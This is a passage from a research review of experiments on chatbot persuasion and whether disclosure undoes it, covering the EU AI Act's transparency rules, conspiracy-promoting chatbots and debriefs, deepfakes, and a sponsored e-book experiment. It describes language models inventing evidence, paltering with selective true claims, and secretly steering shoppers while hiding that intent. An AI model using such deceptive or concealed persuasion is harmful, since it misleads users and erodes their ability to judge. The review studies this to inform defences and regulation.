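Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because people don't think it applies to them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Orchinik and Rand's warning, which was just as general and still reduced persuasion. Timing alone doesn't explain why some warnings fail, either. Advance briefings failed in the small *AI Watchdog* experiment, but both large political experiments also gave their warnings before the conversation.

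A better explanation may be the direction in which the chatbot pushed. The American political chatbots usually argued against what people already thought, so anyone who became suspicious could simply keep their original opinion. The sycophantic chatbot told people that they had behaved well, which many of them probably wanted to believe already. Distrusting it removes some support for that belief but provides no argument against it, so people would have to build the case against themselves to change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related suggestion that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling their warnings left intact.

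If this is right, exposure protects the opinions people already hold better than it corrects opinions that an AI has reinforced. None of these experiments tested the idea directly. A direct test would give users the same warning about a chatbot that argues against some of them and flatters others.

### What Article 50 requires

European law relies mainly on authorship disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to design their products so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is already obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, notices when a system reads people's emotions or sorts them by biometric data, and labels on deepfakes. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human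 has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

All of these duties now apply. The last grace period, which covered machine-readable marks for systems already on the market, ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

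The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, list manipulation at scale among the risks that these duties should reduce. Yet Article 50 does not require a chatbot to reveal what its operator has instructed it to make people believe, how it will try to persuade them, or whether it has been told to hide this. The AI label in the British experiment was modelled on the article's chatbot rule, and it did not reduce the bot's influence. A separate part of the Act bans certain harmful uses of manipulative or deceptive techniques, but that ban does not let users see a chatbot's instructions.

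The guidelines come closer to requiring intent disclosure for AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, agents that deal with people must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. A resident who learns that an agent works for a property developer can guess the agent's goal. It is uncertain how much this would help. The British researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the bot still moved people who saw no further disclosure by 12.6 points.

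Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data, to explain how they chose their audience. They note that a disclosure of purpose can mislead if the operator misreports the purpose, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even if the operator were honest, publishing a misaligned AI's instructions would not disclose its aim, because the instructions would not include the goal the AI had acquired.

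## False beliefs planted by a chatbot and then corrected

The chatbot in the British experiment made mostly accurate claims, so people who read its instructions still had real facts to weigh. Chatbots can also persuade people with made-up claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot had argued for the theory then learned that it had probably misled them, and which of its claims were false.

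### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The researchers did not hide that the chatbot was an AI. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

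In Study 1, 1,092 participants each discussed a theory with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Half of the conversations lasted about five minutes or less. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory (95% CI 12.2 to 15.1) and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it (10.1 to 14.1). The two effects were too close in size to tell which was larger. The study had no untreated group, but earlier similar experiments found almost no change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

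People also thought better of the chatbot that misled them than of the one that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found it less adversarial. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. This difference was small, and in Study 2 it was not quite statistically significant. One reason for the better ratings, Costello and colleagues suggest, is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot arguing against the theory was challenging their judgement. Participants gave these ratings before they learned of the deception, so they don't show whether learning of it caused a backlash.

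### The corrective debrief

Participants who had heard the case for the theory then went through a corrective debrief. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next they talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. Its job was to find and rebut each false claim. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

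In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started, a retained share of about −0.43. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the debrief, ending 3.2 points below where it started, a retained share of about −0.27.

One participant in Study 2 was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after the second chatbot explained, among other things, that the trails are often condensation from aircraft. Most people moved much less. In Study 1, only 7% of those who heard the case for their theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

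The planted belief may have had some lasting effect even though the corrected participants ended below their starting level. The debrief was itself a conversation with an AI that rebutted evidence for the theory, and a conversation against the theory lowers belief even in people who haven't heard the case for it. In Study 1, the group that heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below its starting level, while the corrected participants ended 5.8 points below theirs. In Study 2, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2.

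By this comparison, the corrected participants ended roughly 6 points more favourable to the theory in Study 1 and 10 points in Study 2. If the whole gap were leftover influence, the retained share would be about 0.5 and 0.8, respectively. Those figures are probably too high, because the debrief rebutted particular claims while the chatbot arguing against the theory could use any argument. Still, the debrief "more than undid" the persuasion only relative to participants' starting beliefs.

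The conditions were also close to ideal for a correction. Participants had held their new beliefs for only minutes. The correction came from researchers who admitted arranging the deception, and it went to everyone the chatbot had tried to convince. Outside an experiment, an operator has little reason to confess, a fact-checker rarely has the transcript, and many of the people affected never see the correction. Costello and colleagues report no later follow-up, so we don't know whether the reversal lasted a day. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although the paper cites evidence that this is not a serious problem in online experiments.

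The debrief combined an admission with a rebuttal, and no group received only one of them. The combination may matter. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) report that a general warning about AI did not weaken the influence of the misleading article on trickle-down economics, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated it.

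The third rating covered only the theory the participant had discussed. In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers also measured general belief in conspiracy theories before and after the first conversation, but not after the debrief. In an exploratory analysis of Study 1, they found that the misleading chatbot had raised belief in theories it never mentioned. It is unknown whether the debrief reversed that increase.

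### Accurate claims and a model that refused

Study 3 used the standard GPT-4o again, but with instructions to use only accurate claims in its arguments. Study 4 compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each chatbot to argue for the theory.

| Chatbot | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
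| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o limited to accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so belief fell.

Something similar partly explains the result for GPT-4o when it had to be accurate. In 14.8% of those conversations it did not argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue the other way. In the rest it argued for the theory and still had 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context.

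Paltering is a problem for a debrief designed to rebut false claims because it may contain few of them. The paper's main text gives debrief results for the other three studies but not for the paltering study. In Study 4, the debrief again reversed the effect of the case for the theory. People who had heard the case against the theory also received the debrief, and their belief remained lowered, so the debrief did not just return everyone to their original level of belief.

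Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant, and Gemini produced no detectable change. Participants only stated their intentions, because the researchers didn't want anyone to publish conspiracy theories. Still, the results suggest that the new believers were not yet ready to spread the theory, so a prompt correction would have fewer consequences to undo.

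### Beliefs that survive being discredited

Older psychology research gives reason to be surprised by a full reversal. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates a test of whether they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers had assigned the scores at random. Even after the researchers explained this, the students tended to judge their ability by the false scores. Observers who had watched the test and overheard the explanation also tended to judge the students by them. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*.

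Ross and colleagues found that the students' false views of their own ability generally disappeared when the debriefing also explained belief perseverance itself. A student who thinks she did well can easily come up with reasons why, and those reasons don't depend on the score. The same could happen with a chatbot, since rebutting the chatbot's claims doesn't address arguments the user has thought of herself.

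The *continued influence effect* is a similar finding about news and events. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the liquids did not cause it. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids, even though they remember the details of the report. The correction usually reduces their reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read the claim.

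The effect that remains after a correction can be small. Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections had removed all of the misinformation's effect.

Corrections reduce belief in misinformation about science, but some false belief remains. In the studies covered by a 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 standard deviations of false belief. The meta-analysis reported that attempts to debunk misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to the pooling of the two measures, with the reduction in belief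 counted as positive and the remaining belief as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose 10 pounds, loses 5, and averages the 5 lost with the 5 not lost to conclude that the diet did nothing.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never claimed corrections had no effect. They wanted to know whether correction outweighed persistence, and they put the correction effect alone at 0.39. So both sides agree that corrections partly work. Neither average can be converted into the share of a false belief that remains after correction, because only 28% of the experiments measured both outcomes. Simmons advises against citing the averages at all because the studies differ so much.

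### Fake videos that viewers know are fake

Some deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, keep part of their influence even over viewers who know they are fake. In one experiment in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), 275 Americans judged whether a fictional official, John Carter, had committed a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The average was 2.14 among people who saw a deepfake of him admitting to a bribe, 0.62 among people who first read that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version in which noise covered the confession. Compared with that last group, the deepfake kept about 37% of its effect when people were warned.

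Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. In an earlier experiment, the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, compared with −0.40 among people who couldn't hear the confession. But Carter exists only in the story, and participants might reasonably treat the video as a clue to what the story's author intended. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

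Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. A deepfake video showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Warning viewers reduced but did not eliminate its influence on their judgements of his guilt. In the second experiment, even a warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's past fraud convictions only halved the effect, compared with an unwarned group that heard her introduced as a respected doctor. The warning said the content was "likely to be false", which left viewers some room to believe it.

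Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of fictional guilt. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) showed people in the United States and the Netherlands deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigration. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians. Fact-checks that rebutted the statements point by point further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, whether or not viewers saw a correction.

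### Why the debrief did better

The debrief may have succeeded partly because it gave people something else to believe. Spearing and colleagues suggest that retracting an accusation leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, which they keep using the accusation to fill. If they learn that the politician wasn't driving, for example, they no longer know who was. The person who gave up on chemtrails could instead explain the trails as condensation. Hey and colleagues note that retracted claims keep less influence when the retraction supplies an alternative explanation, though they often keep some. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reviews the wider literature and reports that refutations which explain the error work better than bare retractions. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological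 Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reaches a similar conclusion.

Timing probably helped as well. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay, after the false claim has been repeated, or when the claim came from a credible source, and better when the source of the misinformation delivers them. Costello and colleagues' participants heard the false claims in a single short conversation and were corrected straight away by another chatbot. A correction would work much less well for someone who had relied on a trusted assistant for months before learning that it lied.

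*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a meta-analysis, seems to conflict with this result. It found that corrections had less effect on real-world misinformation (r = 0.14) than on claims invented by researchers (r = 0.48), so conspiracy theories ought to have been hard to correct. But the debrief mainly had to reverse a 12 to 14 point increase in belief that was minutes old, in people selected for being unsure. Chatbots have also weakened conspiracy beliefs held for much longer, but the debrief did not test long-held beliefs.

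The studies also measured different things. Costello and colleagues asked people directly whether the theory was true. Continued-influence experiments often test how people explain an event, and the Pelosi and Buma experiments measured opinions of a politician. People can reject a claim when asked about it and still let it affect other judgements, so their stated beliefs may really have reversed without the claim losing all its influence.

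The effect of a correction may also be temporary. The sleeper effect, the delayed rise in agreement that Hovland and Weiss observed, got its name from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, whose opinions an army film had changed more after nine weeks than after five days. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, reviewed the later experiments and found the effect was stronger when the message was persuasive and the reason to distrust it came afterwards, as it does in a debrief. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warnings on fake news, which helped readers only briefly before their partisan bias returned.

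The debrief's effect may last longer than a warning's because the debrief contained arguments, which people can remember along with the claims they rebut. A follow-up would have to account for belief having fallen below its starting level. Kumkale and Albarracín do not count a return from below that level as a sleeper effect, because it may only mean that an overreaction has worn off. If belief in Study 1 had risen 5.8 points over the next month, people would only have become as unsure as they were before talking to the chatbot.

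## Debunking chatbots and whether truthful persuasion survives disclosure

The experiments in which chatbots planted conspiracy beliefs adapted an earlier method for using a chatbot to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Participants in the earlier studies knew they were talking to an AI, and nearly everything it told them was true. Their belief in the theories fell and was still lower two months later, so truthful persuasion may survive exposure better than lies do.

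### Lower belief two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The chatbot either answered that evidence and argued against the theory, or talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

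In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 0–100 scale when the chatbot argued against the theory (95% CI 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, belief fell by about 20% from its initial level among people who heard the arguments.

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months. At two months, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the conversation (−2.24 to 2.31). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

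A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. The chatbot did not detectably reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. This is consistent with true beliefs being harder to dislodge, but only 1.2% of participants named such a conspiracy, and the chatbot may have agreed that it happened.

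A later study, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), tried the method on conspiracy theories that were only days old. It ran one experiment after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). The debunking chatbot reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than a chat about something else did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did.

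Because almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more on open questions and advice to wait until more was known. So some of its influence did not come from facts that people could look up.

The researchers' later questions were only about new events, not the same theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. After a shooting at a Michigan church soon after Kirk's death, people who had talked to the chatbot believed conspiracy theories about the shooting no less than other people did, although they scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. The evidence that debunking weakens a belief for months therefore comes mainly from the 2024 study.

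### When people think the chatbot is human

Everyone in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI, so there was no uninformed group to use in calculating how much of the effect survives disclosure. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o then argued with all 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5, with no significant difference between the two labels.

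The label "expert" did not convince everyone who saw it that a human was replying. Afterwards, 45% of these participants wrote something that implied a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report very strong statistical support for a model with no effect of the label. But they tested the label together with the chatbot's conversational style and every interaction between them, so this is weaker evidence against a small effect of the label alone.

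Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which studied 554 British and American participants who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with belief among people who chatted about the fire service, theirs fell by 7.88 points when they knew their partner was an AI and by 13.76 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

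The retained share is 0.57, with a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.81 given the uncertainty in the gap between the labels. This estimate may be too low, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving 182 in the human-label group. If those 87 had changed their minds only as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the share would be about 0.66.

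Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on personal matters such as health, and that attitudes to AI have become more negative since the earlier experiment. Their participants saw the labelled AI as less neutral than the supposed human. The researchers also did more than the earlier experiment to make the human convincing, using spelling mistakes, delayed replies and sessions only during office hours, so theirs is probably the better test of what people do when they believe the speaker is human. Knowing that the speaker was an AI made truthful debunking less effective, at least on this topic, but it still worked.

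### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

Epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge and belief, distinguish two ways new evidence can weaken a belief. *Rebutting* evidence is a reason to think the belief is false. *Undercutting* evidence is a reason to think the belief is poorly supported, and it leaves open whether the belief is true.

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that landlords in a nearby city took 15% of their flats off the rental market after the city capped rents. She then learns that a landlords' association runs the chatbot. This is undercutting evidence, because it gives her less reason to trust the chatbot's figure but doesn't suggest that the figure is wrong. If she then finds in the city's housing register that as many flats are rented as before the cap, she has rebutting evidence, which does suggest that the figure is wrong.

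Suppose she had checked the register before she learned who ran the chatbot. If the figure was true, the register confirmed it, so her belief no longer depends on the chatbot and learning about the landlords gives her no reason to drop it. If the figure was invented, the register contradicted it and she would have rejected it already. Unlike most invented claims, a true claim can gain support that survives the exposure of its source.

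But this only helps people who check. A tenant who takes the chatbot's word has the same reason to believe a true figure as an invented one, so learning who runs the chatbot should make her equally doubtful of both. Whether a claim is true should therefore make little difference when people first learn who is behind it. It should matter more later, when they have had time to look the claim up or hear from someone who has.

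### Discrediting a truthful source

Truthful chatbots lose influence when people have reason to distrust them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the economists' view, under instructions not to fabricate evidence or deceive anyone.

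Before talking to the chatbot, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had ties to that party. The warning is undercutting evidence because it has no bearing on what rent control does. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without the warning and by 0.86 with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (95% CI 16 to 40), a retained share of 0.72. A milder warning that left out Altman reduced the effect by 23%.

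People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more rather than ignoring the chatbot. British participants who read a chatbot's hidden instructions reacted in much the same way, and its mostly accurate claims influenced them half as much.

Neither experiment included a chatbot that argued with lies, so we don't know whether truthfulness helped the chatbots' influence survive disclosure. The manipulative advice chatbot in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* kept a smaller share of its influence (0.22). But participants in that study received warnings about particular replies mid-conversation, which could explain the difference even if truthfulness had no effect.

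An AI label can even favour false claims. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 433 Chinese participants rated eight social media posts about food safety and disease. The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of misleading ones. The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which would make a false claim that sounds factual more believable.

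A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had deliberately picked correct posts that people in a pretest found credible and misleading posts that they found doubtful, so less confidence would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle. Either way, the label did not help people tell true from false. But participants rated credibility straight after reading each post, so the experiment does not show what happens to a true belief that someone has had time to check.

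### Listeners who don't check

Costello and colleagues, who ran the experiments on planting conspiracy beliefs, argue that people can't check a chatbot's accuracy during a conversation, so anything that looks like a fact can persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Across four experiments, participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. In the early conversations, some AI advisers were always right and others were always wrong.

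When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to trust the reliable AI more, following its advice 67% of the time and the unreliable AI's 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. They apparently could not recognise bad advice from the arguments alone, even on questions they could in principle have worked out themselves.

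Participants in the experiments were told not to use outside sources, which made checking harder than it normally is. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted just over a minute. Someone who cares about the answer and has a search engine may do better. But many people ask chatbots about unfamiliar things to avoid that work. On some subjects, such as career advice, the right answer may not become clear for years, if ever.

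Participants in the first experiment also had trouble telling dishonesty from error. They noticed that the unreliable AI was often wrong, but thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. Someone who attributes a false claim to an honest mistake has less reason to doubt the chatbot's other claims.

### More persuasive and less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate, the opposite of what might be expected if truth gave a large advantage. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models, most of them about political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

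Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation. Instructing them to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

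The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive for a given total number of claims. Instructing one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, which have less true evidence to support them, limiting it to accurate claims made it much less persuasive.

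If false claims persuade no better than true ones, correcting them may leave much of a chatbot's influence in place. Even in the most persuasive set-ups, a perfect fact-check would find no error in about 70% of the claims.

Mostly accurate conversations didn't always have lasting effects either. A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, whereas the 2024 debunking effect had hardly faded after two months. The debunking chatbot was more accurate, but it was also correcting beliefs about what had happened, while Hackenburg's participants were giving opinions on policy. People may return to an old opinion because it suits their values, even if they found nothing wrong with the facts.

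### True claims chosen to mislead

The argument that truthful persuasion survives disclosure better also applies to true claims selected to mislead. Suppose the landlords' figure is accurate and the register confirms it, but the chatbot left out that neighbouring cities without rent caps lost just as many flats in the same years. Checking the figure then makes the tenant more confident in a false conclusion about what the cap did.

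Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. In the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, chatbots arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies, and by 5.1 points in the study that required accurate claims. True statements can mislead through presentation as well as selection. Studies of human communication summarised in *JANUS* (2026) found that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret what they hear.

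Checking claims one at a time does not reveal what the speaker left out. The tenant needs to know how the chatbot chose its evidence, and learning that it was working for landlords at least gives her a reason to look for the other side. It can be reasonable to discount even accurate claims from such a source, so the British participants who discounted a mostly accurate chatbot after reading its instructions may have been reasoning well.

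The debunking chatbot was also one-sided, since its instructions were to persuade people as effectively as possible. Selecting evidence is misleading if the omitted evidence would have changed the conclusion. It almost certainly would not for the chemtrails theory, but it might for a disputed policy, so a chatbot could mislead people about the policy even if a fact-checker found all its claims accurate.

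### The experiment that would settle it

No experiment has yet given people the same disclosure after true and false persuasion and then measured their beliefs weeks later. The closest is the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, in which the corrective debrief undid the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory but not of arguments against one.

That is encouraging, but a conversation that rebuts false claims is bound to weaken a case built on those claims more than one built on true claims. The models were also allowed to invent evidence when arguing against the theories, so the debunking was not purely truthful. And participants gave their final ratings in the same session.

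A better test would use questions with known but unfamiliar answers, which people could look up afterwards. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four chatbots:

- one that argues for the right answer with a fair selection of true claims
- one that argues for a wrong answer with invented claims
- one that argues for a wrong answer with carefully selected true claims
- one that talks about something else, to show how much answers change anyway.

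After the conversation, half of those who had heard an argument would learn that the chatbot had instructions to convince them of its answer. The disclosure would use the same wording for everyone and would not reveal which answer was right. Participants would rate their beliefs before and after the conversation, after the disclosure, and a month later, when they would also report whether they had looked anything up.

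If true claims hold up better because people check them, the retained shares for true and invented claims should be similar on the first day and further apart after a month, mainly because of the people who looked something up. If the shares are still similar after a month, truth gives little protection in practice. If selectively chosen true claims last as well as honest ones, a belief that survives exposure is no evidence that the persuasion was honest.

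Such an experiment would leave some people misinformed for a month, so the questions would have to be harmless. It would also need many participants. DiGiuseppe and Robison had more than 500 people in each group, and the loss they measured could still have been anywhere from 16% to 40%. Detecting a modest difference between two such losses would take several times as many people.

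## Shoppers who learned that a chatbot had steered them

Almost all the experiments so far measured opinions or intentions. People can change an answer on a rating scale without giving anything up, but to undo a choice they made on a chatbot's advice, shoppers have to give up the product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people would do that. They had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book, told them which books the system had been promoting, and then let them swap their book for cash.

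### Five ways to promote a book

The participants, who all read e-books regularly, searched a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles for one book they expected to receive afterwards. The software displayed books and secretly marked a random fifth of them as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The experiment had five conditions:

- **Search:** a search engine put the sponsored books at the top of each page.
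- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot showed five books per request, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuading chatbot:** the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled chatbot:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those had a "Sponsored" label.
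- **Concealing chatbot:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
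|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The large increase came from what the persuading chatbot wrote about the books. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, as did replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot. The persuasion worked with all five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

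The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower when those books were labelled, a difference that could be due to chance (95% CI −12.6 to 1.1). With the neutral chatbot as the baseline, the retained share is 0.83 (roughly 0.63 to 1.03). The comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one, because the researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February.

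The British participants who read a chatbot's hidden instructions resisted much more, with a retained share of about half. One reason may be that the "Sponsored" label showed which book the chatbot favoured, but not that the chatbot was also disparaging the other four. Shoppers are also used to advertising, and a book can be a good choice even if somebody paid to promote it.

Only 39.9% of people in the labelled condition said they had noticed bias, even though they had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot. Some participants may also have thought that openly labelled promotion did not count as bias, so the low figure doesn't prove that they missed the promotion.

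### What the chatbot gave up by hiding its intent

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made its persuasion less effective and harder to detect. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and detection accuracy fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

The chatbot's descriptions help explain why. When it wasn't told to be subtle, it praised sponsored books in superlatives almost every time and often told people that the book suited their tastes. It described the other books flatly or added warnings, for example that a book was not for everyone. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

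When it had to hide its intent, the chatbot cut back on many of these tactics. The gap in description length shrank to 29 words, partly because it was told to write descriptions of similar length. Relative to the other books, it tied sponsored books to people's tastes about half as often as before, and it nearly stopped giving the others perfunctory descriptions. It still used superlatives and still added warnings about the alternatives, though less often.

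The warnings and the flat descriptions, which made the alternatives less appealing, were the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice. Differences in tactics accounted for 57% of the gap in persuasion between the two chatbots. This is a statistical association, because the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them with shoppers who were easy to persuade.

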